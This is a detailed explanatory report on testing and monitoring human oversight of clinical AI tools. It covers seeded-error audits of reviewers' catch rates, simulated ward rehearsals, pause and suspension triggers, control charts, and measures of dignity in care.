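Even a flawless silent trial provides no evidence about reliance, because nobody can rely on output they cannot see. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation in the British health service, counts the absence of automation bias as a safety advantage of hiding the output. That advantage lasts only until the hospital starts displaying the output, when the risk of automation bias returns.

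### Whether a usability test would reveal over-reliance

Makers of medical devices already have to consider how people use them. Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, manufacturers are expected to identify mistakes that users could make, work out which could cause harm, improve the design through repeated tests, and evaluate the finished interface in the riskiest situations. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment, recommends a final test in which at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group perform the critical tasks under simulated conditions. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all.

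Staff could pass such a test and still over-rely on the software. Suppose 15 pharmacists each have to open a draft, find the drug chart, change a dose that the tester has named, and send the letter. If all 15 succeed, the hospital knows they can correct an error once somebody has pointed it out, but not whether they would have noticed it themselves.

The test can reveal over-reliance if the manufacturer treats "notice that the draft is wrong" as a critical task and includes wrong drafts without warning participants. Both documents allow this, but 15 people are too few to establish a high catch rate. If the true catch rate were only 82%, all 15 would still catch a single planted error about 5% of the time. To rule out a catch rate below 90% at the same confidence level, 29 participants in a row would have to catch the error.

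DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system in live care. Its reporting items include errors, risks to patients, and how users interacted with the system, including how often they agreed with it and why they departed from its advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following DECIDE-AI when studying usability, automation bias and overrides after a silent trial. But the guideline doesn't define acceptable results, so a study could follow every item and still report that clinicians missed most of the system's errors.

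### Software that stands in for the clinician

Clinicians' time is expensive, so some researchers simulate the clinicians as well. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a test platform for software that rates depression and post-traumatic stress from recorded interviews. Simulated psychologists confirm, raise or lower the AI's ratings. The researchers generated 480,000 simulations from 276 interviews and report that adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's ratings by 23%.

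The platform is useful for clicking through the real dashboard thousands of times to find broken buttons, slow pages and missing log entries before any clinician spends an afternoon testing it. Cenacchi and colleagues present it as preparation for studies with people, and it could serve that purpose well.

The finding about acceptance is much weaker because it depends on behaviour that the researchers wrote into the program. The artificial psychologist chooses its action at random, using preset weights. The starting weight for confirming a rating is 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on a risk score calculated from the AI's own rating. To represent the effort of overriding, the program switches to confirming the rating if it picks an override whose probability is below a set threshold.

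This rule can only raise acceptance. For example, if a case has a weight of 0.7 for confirming and an illustrative weight of 0.2 for overriding, the program confirms 78% of the time and overrides 22%, ignoring the random noise it adds. Setting the threshold at 25% would turn every override into a confirmation and raise acceptance to 100% without providing any evidence about psychologists.

A worse problem for testing oversight is that the program's choice of action doesn't depend on anything in the recording or on whether the AI's rating is correct. It is equally likely to confirm a given rating whether that rating is right or wrong. The platform therefore cannot estimate how many errors a real psychologist would catch, even with 480 million simulations.

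### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

A physical simulation with real doctors is far more informative. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed each one doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and could change the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

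The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice. That is plausible, but the 92% combines two behaviours, and the abstract compares it with the 29% for safe advice, which excludes requests for help. Comparing 83% with 29% is fairer because both figures exclude those requests. Doctors asked for senior help in 36% of the cases with safe advice, and in 40% of all cases before they had seen any advice, so many of the requests were not a response to an AI error.

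Stopping a safe recommendation takes time, but it is not necessarily a wrongful override, because the doctor's own dose may also be safe and nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis. If the same rates held for a system that gave unsafe advice 5% of the time, doctors would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe recommendations in every 1,000. Only about one stop in eight would prevent unsafe treatment, and staff might well tire of stopping the system.

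Doctors could also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between the two, but the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors would normally give, so even a small influence produced a large change. A hospital that recorded only whether doctors pressed "stop" would miss this influence.

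Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. Two switches are too few to estimate how often this happens on a ward, but a test with one person at a screen could not have detected it.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the same doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704). They did not clearly look more at the explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they had looked at them. Festor and colleagues add that doctors did not look significantly more at the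 chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They may have recognised the bad doses simply because the numbers were extreme.

The 83% is hard to apply to subtler errors because the unsafe advice used extreme doses, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made doctors look better at stopping it. The doctors also had no time pressure, knew that nobody had yet tested the system in live care, and received unsafe advice in a third of their cases. These conditions probably made them more careful than they would be on a night shift with a familiar tool. The study shows that a rehearsal in a realistic room can reveal a lot, but a hospital running its own also needs to include realistic errors and pressure.

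### Checking text that the AI has written

Drafted text poses a different problem because the reviewer has to judge many statements at once and rewrite some of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. A hospital should therefore time the whole job in its rehearsal, including the rewriting.

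How staff make corrections also affects safety. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts themselves, and corrected others by telling the model what to change. Instructing the model took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. The study had too few doctors to reliably estimate how common such errors are. Still, because a reviewer may notice one mistake and create another while fixing it, a tester should score the text that finally goes out.

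Rehearsals should include more scenarios in which the AI draft omits something important than scenarios with any other kind of error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) explains that a busy clinician has to go beyond the patient's question and run through a separate mental checklist to find what a draft has left out. For example, a reply about a rash may answer the question correctly but fail to ask whether the patient has started a new drug.

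Gallifant and colleagues ran a randomised crossover study in which 17 research staff recorded side effects from 20 clinical notes, half with AI suggestions taken from the notes and half without. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds. Staff got all six current severity grades right on 26% of notes with the suggestions and 19% without them.

Agreement between staff rose much more, from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accuracy of individual severity grades rose only from 80% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff would show this pattern if they copied the AI's labels, right or wrong. They improved more clearly at recording whether the treating doctor blamed the drug (from 86% to 93%), so any copying was at least partly useful. Gallifant and colleagues say their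 study could not separate better consistency from complacency. Seeded errors would have helped to separate them, and a hospital can add some to a similar exercise.

### Preparing a workflow simulation

The team should first watch people do the job. Habli and colleagues recommend starting with an analysis of human work that covers people's abilities and needs, their tasks and tools, the physical workspace and the organisation around them. An observer may find that on Fridays the pharmacist checks only the drafts that a nurse has queried, even though the written procedure says to compare each draft with the drug chart. The observer may also find that two pharmacists share one login. A rehearsal based only on the written procedure would not test how staff actually work.

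The team should then follow one output from the moment the model produces it. For a discharge draft, it should record when and on which screen the draft appears, who can open it before the pharmacist does, and which copies leave the ward. This can reveal ways to bypass review without running any scenarios, such as a nurse being able to print the list for the patient before the pharmacist has checked it.

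The rehearsal needs a copy of the software that cannot send anything to real patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a separate inbox for testing AI message tools outside the live patient record. The test version should have the same layout and delays as the real one, because a pharmacist may behave differently if the chart opens instantly in the test but takes 20 seconds on the ward.

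Scenarios should cover the conditions under which checking is most likely to fail:

| Condition | How to stage it | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Busy shift | Twelve drafts arrive in an hour, with two phone calls | Whether checks get shorter towards the end |
| Handover | One pharmacist leaves halfway through a check and another takes over | Whether the second pharmacist assumes the first has finished |
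| Missing data | The family doctor's list fails to load | Whether the pharmacist finds another source or signs anyway |
| Urgent patient | Transport arrives before the check is complete | Whether the letter leaves unchecked |
| Disagreement | A doctor insists that a wrong draft is right | Whether a junior pharmacist holds the letter |

Before the first session, the hospital should write down what counts as a pass, based on the result for the patient. For example, it could require that the copy sent to the family doctor contains the correct dose. A criterion like "the pharmacist engages with the draft" is too vague for anyone to fail. Sessions should also include correct drafts under the same pressure, because otherwise a pharmacist could pass by distrusting every draft.

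Afterwards, the team should ask each participant to describe what happened before revealing which drafts were wrong, because people who know the answer tend to remember having had doubts. The team can then go through the recording with them and ask what they looked at and why they stopped checking. Staff should also be told that the errors were planted, as the intensive care doctors were, so that they don't start using the system on the ward with a false idea of how reliable it is. Their opinions can help explain a failure but shouldn't overturn the result.

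### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose the silent trial showed that the model sometimes omits medicines that doctors restart on the morning of discharge, because it writes its draft at 8 a.m. The hospital builds a scenario around this error. A fictitious patient, Mrs Hill, takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. Her doctors paused it for a procedure and restarted it at 10 a.m. The drug chart shows the restart, but the draft omits the drug.

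The session runs from 11 a.m. to noon. The pharmacist has 12 drafts to check at four minutes each, which leaves 12 minutes for everything else. Mrs Hill's draft is ninth in the queue. Another patient, Mr Shaw, has a similar history, but his doctors permanently stopped his blood thinner after a bleed, so his draft correctly omits it. The other ten drafts are also correct.

At 11:35, a team member playing a nurse reports that Mrs Hill's transport has arrived early. If the pharmacist questions the draft, a team member playing a junior doctor replies that the blood thinner is "still on hold", which the chart contradicts. The pharmacist can open the chart, hold the letter, or phone the senior doctor, who will confirm the restart.

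A session passes if, before Mrs Hill leaves, her printed list and the family doctor's copy both include the blood thinner at the correct dose, and Mr Shaw's list still omits it. A pharmacist who notices that the drug is missing from Mrs Hill's list but doesn't get both copies corrected before she leaves fails. Because this error is so dangerous, the hospital decides in advance that all 12 pharmacists must pass, each in a separate session, and that if any of them fails, it will change the workflow and rehearse again.

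Suppose nine pharmacists pass and three fail. Two of the three signed Mrs Hill's draft without opening the chart. The third opened the chart, overruled the junior doctor and corrected the list, but the software had already sent the original draft to the family doctor when the nurse printed the patient's copy. The hospital now has two faults to fix. The first two pharmacists missed the error under pressure, and the hospital can examine whether this was because of the time they had, the screen or their trust in the draft. More training would not have helped the third, who did everything right, so the software has to hold every copy until the pharmacist signs.

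After making these changes, the hospital repeats the session with new patients and a different omitted medicine, since everyone will now be looking for blood thinners. Even if all 12 pass, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as about 78%. The rehearsal can show that the workflow breaks and where, but the hospital still needs the larger seeded-error test to support its claim of 90%.

### Starting small under supervision

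A rehearsal leaves out some problems that appear in real use. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, first ran its AI Consult tool in the background of visits without showing clinicians its alerts. It then gave clinicians an induction period to get used to the tool while the team improved it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that response times rose dramatically as simultaneous requests increased. A rehearsal with one clinician at a time would not have produced that load.

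Penda also kept the tool running silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so the team could see which alerts those clinicians would have received and compare similar visits with and without visible advice. A hospital could do the same by showing drafts to pharmacists on two wards and hiding them on two others.

During the supervised start, a second pharmacist should check every list against the chart before the patient leaves, without seeing what the first one changed. Otherwise, errors the first pharmacist misses will go undetected. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* also recommends explicit human approval, limited privileges for the software and a tested fallback. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive health, adds that a pilot should record whether the system changes decisions as intended and why clinicians override it.

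A small start produces few errors to learn from. At a 5% error rate, 200 drafts contain about ten wrong ones. If the first pharmacist corrects eight of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If none of 300 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The pharmacists also know that the model is new and that a colleague is checking their work, so they are probably at their most careful. A good result at this stage is a better reason to add a third ward while keeping the second check than to remove that check.

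## Setting and testing the conditions for stopping

A system that does well under close supervision can still fail later, for example after a software update or a change in the hospital's patients. The hospital therefore needs pause conditions, which are rules set in advance for when a clinician stops using the output for a patient and when the organisation suspends the system. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that, before launching a tool, health IT leaders now design a way to switch it off. This is of little use unless staff know when to switch the tool off and how to work without it.

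### One patient or the whole hospital

A pharmacist who sees that a draft medication list omits a blood thinner can write that list by hand and keep using the model for the next patient. If five drafts in one morning omit blood thinners, the fault probably lies in the model or its data, and the hospital has to stop using the model everywhere.

| | Setting one output aside | Suspending the system |
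|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The output conflicts with the patient or the chart, or an input is missing | Several patients have the same fault, an audit result crosses a preset limit, or an error causes serious harm |
| Who may act | Any reviewer, without permission | Any reviewer for their own ward; a named manager, on call at all hours, for the hospital |
| How fast | Before anyone acts on the output | Within a set time of the first report, such as 30 minutes |
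| What replaces it | The reviewer's own work on that case | A manual routine with enough staff for every case |
| What the hospital needs before restart | Nothing for the next patient, but somebody logs the case and looks for repeats | A known cause, a fix that works on the affected cases, a short silent run and a fresh audit of reviewers |

A written right to set an output aside may not be enough. The AI Incident Database describes a case in which a hospital's AI raised a sepsis alert for a patient, and the protocol called for a large volume of intravenous fluid. A nurse named Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Even though Hart spoke up and refused, the patient's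 safety still depended on a doctor overhearing by chance.

An output can also influence reviewers after they set it aside. The intensive care doctors in the mock ward changed their doses after unsafe advice even though they rejected most of it. For a high-risk decision, the safest replacement is probably a colleague who hasn't seen the output.

Suspending a model should be easier than reinstating it, but suspension also has risks. If a sepsis model finds patients whom nurses would miss, switching it off without extra observation rounds may harm some of them. The hospital should therefore plan the manual routine before it sets the threshold for suspension.

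### What should trigger a pause

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusual input | The family doctor's lists stop loading | Set the affected outputs aside; suspend if the feed stays down |
| Disagreement with bedside findings | A low sepsis score for a confused patient who is breathing fast | Follow the bedside findings and report the case |
| Software change | The vendor updates the model, or the hospital updates a scanner | Hide the output until it passes a check on local cases |
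| Drop in accuracy | More outputs are wrong in the monthly audit | Audit more cases; suspend if the drop is large or lasts |
| Fall in the catch rate | Reviewers miss more seeded errors than the limit allows | Suspend, or add a second reviewer while investigating |
| Serious incident | A patient bleeds after a wrong dose passes review | Suspend that use until the cause is known |
| Staff unable to keep up | Alerts go unanswered and checks run late | Send fewer cases through the system, or suspend it |

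Missing inputs are among the easiest faults to detect automatically. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Mayo Clinic team monitored a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The team used four colours to show clinicians the model's status. Yellow meant possible trouble, such as day-old scores, and clinicians were to use their discretion. Red meant a serious fault, such as an input missing altogether, and clinicians were not to use the tool until the team had fixed the fault.

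The Mayo team checked the model on Mondays and Thursdays, usually for five to ten minutes. A fault that arose after Thursday's check could go unnoticed until Monday. That delay may be acceptable for palliative care referrals but would be far too long for discharge medicines. In one fault, the model appeared to be receiving fewer and fewer results from troponin tests, which detect heart damage, because the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognise.

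A software change is reason to pause clinical AI even when nobody has seen an error. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) gives two examples. After an upgrade to a mammography system changed its images, the recall rate of an unchanged AI tool tripled, and the tool flagged nearly half of all studies. In the second example, software that measures lung nodules was updated, and the old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of the scans compared. In about 20% of patients, the measured size changed enough to alter follow-up.

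Incident reports are a much weaker basis for deciding that a change was harmful. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a navigation device for sinus surgery. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so on the market, before its maker added AI, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since then. The reports are unconfirmed and do not establish cause, the number of operations may have changed, and the device's current owner denies any link to the AI. A hospital that saw such a jump would still have good reason to pause use of the device before investigating.

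A hospital that waits for a serious incident before it stops using an AI tool will usually stop too late, partly because staff often cannot tell whether an error has occurred. The patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

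### A suspension at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan suspended a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many alerts. The hospital's AI governance committee made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair.

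Wong and colleagues counted the alerts that the model generated at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's:

| Week, counted from each hospital's first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
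| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The two publications explain the alerts differently. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious and blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it later receives. COVID-19 had made fever a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but they point out that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the patients left on the wards were sicker. Many of the alerts may have been correct.

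The pause was defensible on either account, because even accurate alerts don't protect patients if nurses can't respond to them. A hospital therefore needs separate triggers for accuracy and workload. It should also count alerts automatically. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case and reached 15% two weeks after it. If Michigan's figures were similar, a weekly count would have given staff reason to consider a pause at least a week before the hospital acted.

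Neither publication reports what replaced the alerts, when the alerts returned or what the committee required before that, though these details would help other hospitals most. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), a study of 227,091 hospital stays, found that the model's second version still produced many alerts, few of them correct.

### Choosing a threshold for the catch rate

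Suppose a radiology department uses software that marks fractures, and needs its reviewers to catch 80% of the software's errors. Each month it audits them on 20 outputs known to be wrong, and suspends the software if they catch 12 or fewer. If the true catch rate is *c* and reviewers catch each error independently, the chance of suspension in any month is the sum of the chances of every result from 0 to 12:

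chance of suspension = Σ (20 choose *k*) *c*^*k* (1 − *c*)^(20 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 12

A team still at 80% will trigger the rule by bad luck in about 3% of months. A team that has fallen to 50% will trigger it in about 87%. The department could also choose a looser or tighter limit:

| Suspend if reviewers catch | Team still at 80% | Team fallen to 70% | Team fallen to 50% | At least one false suspension in a year at 80% |
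|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0.3% | 5% | 59% | 3% |
| 12 or fewer | 3% | 23% | 87% | 32% |
| 14 or fewer | 20% | 58% | 98% | 93% |

The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the software reads 1,200 X-rays a month and gets 5% wrong, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% lets through 18 more errors every month. A false suspension slows reading for some days, and staff may miss some fractures that the software would have found. A department that can easily work without the software should choose the tighter limit.

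No single limit deals well with a team at 70%. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, which help here. The department could suspend if reviewers catch 12 or fewer errors. If they catch 13 or 14, it could run a second audit of 20 errors within a week and suspend if they again catch 14 or fewer. This rule would falsely suspend a team at 80% in about 6% of months, and would stop a team at 70% in about 44% and a team at 50% in about 98%. A single limit of 13 does worse in each case (9%, 39% and 94%). However, the two-step rule requires a second audit in about one month in six, even when nothing is wrong.

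These figures apply only if the same mix of reviewers takes part each month. If the department audits its two weakest reviewers in March, the team may fail even though no one's performance has changed. The total can also hide one reviewer who catches almost nothing.

### Keeping test cases away from patients

The department can use old X-rays under invented names, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and give them patient numbers that match nobody in the hospital's records. The software should block every test report, normal or abnormal, from leaving the department, and then show the reader a notice that the case was a test. Somebody outside the reading team should keep the list, confirm that all 20 cases have left the queue, and test the block before each audit.

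Adding 20 wrong outputs to a month's work raises the share of errors from 5% to about 6.6%, so errors stay nearly as rare as usual. Instead of planting errors, the department could have a second radiologist re-read real cases, but finding 20 of the software's errors would mean re-reading about 400 X-rays. Re-reading does let the department correct any real errors it finds.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time between limits that show its normal range. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose using these charts, long familiar to hospital quality teams, to monitor clinical AI. They distinguish common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable system, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change such as a new treatment guideline. A point outside the limits suggests a special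 cause, so the hospital should investigate.

For example, if radiologists normally disagree with the software on 5% of 1,200 X-rays a month, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,200), or about 0.63 percentage points. Limits are commonly set three standard errors either side of the average, here at 3.1% and 6.9%. A monthly rate of 6% needs no action, but a rate of 8% does. A rate of 2% also needs action, because the radiologists may have stopped checking.

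A chart that shows each month separately is slow to reveal a small, lasting decline. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence across months. In the audit of 20 errors, a team that catches 80% misses four a month on average. The department could start a running total at zero, add each month's misses minus five, never let the total fall below zero, and suspend the software when the total reaches four. A team that missed exactly six errors every month would trigger this rule in the fourth month but would never trigger the monthly rule, which requires eight misses.

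With realistic scatter, the chart is only modestly better than the monthly rule. For a team that catches 80% of errors, it would give a false alarm about every 38 months, compared with every 31 under the monthly rule, and both would take about four months on average to detect a fall to 70%. Auditing more errors would help much more than using a better chart. Auditing 40 errors a month and suspending at 27 or fewer catches would cut the average delay to under two and a half months, with false suspensions in about 4% of months.

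Hospitals also have to chart the right measure. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model ranked patients by risk well enough to pass the usual test, but most of those it flagged as high-risk did not return. A chart of the ranking score would have shown no problem while care teams learned to ignore the alerts.

### Warnings about single cases

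The Ensemble Monitoring Model is meant to help a radiologist judge whether to trust the output for an individual scan, which monthly charts cannot do. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with software that checks brain scans for bleeding. Five other models, built in different ways, assess the same scan, and the share that agree with the main software indicates how much confidence to place in its answer. The radiologist can then accept the output, look more closely or ask for a second opinion. A hospital can use the method with a commercial product because it needs no access to the main software's code or training data.

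Fang and colleagues tested the method on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main software reported a bleed, warnings of low agreement did more good than harm, regardless of how common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit because the software was already right nearly every time. The method is therefore least helpful for catching missed bleeds in low-risk populations, where reviewers are also likely to be least alert.

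High agreement doesn't guarantee that the AI is right either. Fang and colleagues found that the monitor tended to fail on scans that are hard for radiologists too, such as those with very faint bleeds. If all six models miss the same bleed, the radiologist sees 100% agreement and may check less carefully than with no score. A hospital should include such cases in its seeded-error test before it relies on the score. It would also need labelled scans to train the five models. In the study, the models' performance varied by sex, age and race.

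### When good treatment makes a model look bad

A model's measured accuracy sometimes drops because the model is helping. If it predicts a patient's collapse and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks wrong afterwards, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

A hospital that suspends a model when its measured accuracy falls below a threshold might suspend one whose alerts are preventing harm. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without any response to the alerts, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the other 900. The model's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are right, is 40%, and its sensitivity, the share of deteriorations it flags, is 80%. If the alerts lead doctors to prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations, the hospital sees only 20 among the flagged patients, so the positive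 predictive value appears to be 20% and the sensitivity 67%.

In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and positive predictive value about 65% too low when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. They propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value − (change in the deterioration rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged)

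In the example, the model cut deterioration by 20 in 1,000, or 0.02, and flagged a tenth of patients, so the correction gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40. The 0.02 is hard to know because the hospital has to estimate how much the treatment helps, and cannot prove that it has accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not suit a sepsis model that keeps updating its score.

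The simplest alternative is to hide the model's output for a random group of patients, but this becomes hard to justify once clinicians regard the model as part of normal care. Monitoring patient outcomes instead gives ambiguous results, because outcomes can change for many other reasons.

The objection is sound, but a vendor could use it to explain away any decline. One check is to look at patients the model did not flag. If the model affects care only through its alerts, it cannot have changed these patients' outcomes, so a rise in deterioration among them is not a result of the model's success. The objection also doesn't apply to the audit of seeded errors, or to tasks such as finding fractures, where treatment doesn't change the right answer.

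### What the Royal College of Radiologists asks for

The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on AI that reads medical images in British hospitals is mostly advice, though one part restates a legal duty to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and its installation date. Departments should name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. They should monitor people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether it handles every relevant image promptly) and product (whether it is accurate). Staff should report harm and near misses through the hospital's own system and to the national regulator.

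The Royal College of Radiologists leaves each department to set its own thresholds, in proportion to clinical risk. It names extra monitoring, more sampling and "temporary suspension pending review" as possible responses to falling sensitivity or growing disagreement between AI and staff. In its example, disagreement over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts closer monitoring and a review of the cases.

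The example omits the number of cases, so readers cannot tell whether that rise is meaningful. With 100 cases per audit, the upper control limit for a 3% baseline is about 8.1%, so 8% could be chance. With 1,000 cases, the limit is about 4.6%, and 8% is a clear alarm. The guidance also does not specify who may suspend a system, how quickly, or what a department must show before restarting it. It recommends that staff practise overriding wrong outputs in simulation, but not that they rehearse a shutdown.

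### Rehearsing a pause

A hospital can test its pause conditions with an unannounced drill. Staff should know that drills take place, but not when. For example, the hospital could add five invented patients to the live queue of discharge lists one morning, all with drafts that omit a blood thinner. A second pharmacist would check every real list that day, and a safety lead could end the drill at once if a real emergency arose.

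The team first measures the time to notice, from the first faulty draft to the first report of a pattern. A pharmacist who corrects all five drafts without reporting the pattern has protected those patients but failed this part of the drill, because other wards would still be receiving faulty drafts. The team then measures the time to stop, from the first report until the drafts are gone from every screen. If noticing takes 65 minutes and stopping takes 45, a hospital with 12 wards that each receive five drafts an hour would have produced about 110 drafts by the time they stopped. The drill should therefore test whether anyone can list the patients those drafts were for and recheck their letters.

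For the rest of the shift, the ward works without the model. If the rota allows only the 160 minutes needed to check 40 drafts, a pharmacist who takes five minutes to write each list by hand can finish 32, so eight patients have to wait. Before a real suspension, the hospital needs to know about this delay and whether staff can still write a list unaided after a year of checking drafts. One shift is too short to measure the accuracy of handwritten lists, since 40 of them would contain less than one error on average.

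The drill should also show whether junior staff dare to call a pause. The team can have a newly qualified pharmacist encounter the fault while a senior doctor, who is in on the drill, insists that the drafts are fine and the ward is too busy to stop. In the mock intensive care unit, the only two doctors who gave in to pressure to accept unsafe advice were junior. If ten junior pharmacists go through the drill separately and all ten call the pause, the true share of junior pharmacists who would do so could still be as low as about 74%.

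How people are treated after calling a pause by mistake probably matters as much as the written rule. If a junior pharmacist is reprimanded for pausing the model over a draft that was right, colleagues will hear about it and may hesitate when the fault is real. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report concerns and telling them what came of each report. Some drills could therefore use drafts that look odd but are right, such as one that omits a blood thinner because the patient's doctors stopped it that morning.

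## Testing effects on dignity in care

Catch rates and pause conditions deal with wrong outputs, but a system can also do harm when it is right. A bedroom camera may correctly report that a resident has got out of bed but also film her undressing. A correct prediction that a patient has months to live can harm the patient if they first hear it from a stranger in a corridor. Such effects matter most in dignity-sensitive care, where privacy, respect, consent or a say in one's own life is at stake, such as intimate care, dementia care, end-of-life care and assessing what help a person needs.

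### What an observer could check

A promise to "respect residents' dignity" is too vague to test. A care home can make it testable by listing things that somebody could see happen or fail to happen:

| Part of dignity | What an observer could see | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Who sees or hears the person, and how often staff enter the room | Intrusions per true event |
| Being addressed as a person | Whether staff talk to the person or only look at a screen | Minutes of direct contact per day |
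| Consent that can be withdrawn | Whether the device goes off when the person says no | Share of refusals that staff honour, and how fast |
| A say in decisions | Whether the person hears the reasons and states a preference before the decision | Share of people who can say afterwards what the system does and why |
| A way to contest a decision | Whether someone with the power to change the decision looks at it again | Successful challenges, and the time each takes |

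An intrusion is any time staff enter a room, wake someone or look at live footage because of the system. A true event is one where the person needed help.

Dignity measures such as contact time are easy to satisfy without making care more dignified. Contact time rises if a carer spends 20 minutes persuading a resident to wear a sensor, so an observer has to note what happened in those minutes. A ticked box for "explanation given" is weak evidence that the resident understood, and asking them "Who can see the pictures?" is a better check.

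Accuracy can improve while privacy gets worse. Suppose a home with 40 residents has ten falls a month, and its camera software assesses every resident once a minute. The old version detects seven of the falls and raises 100 false alerts. An update makes the software react to smaller movements, so it detects nine falls and raises 400 false alerts. Sensitivity rises from 70% to 90%. Specificity stays above 99.9%, because 400 false alerts are a tiny share of about 1.7 million assessments a month. But if staff respond to every alert, intrusions per true event rise from about 15 to about 45. Residents get 150 more needless visits for each extra fall detected. Some residents would accept that and others would not, but nobody can ask them about it if the validation report gives only sensitivity and specificity.

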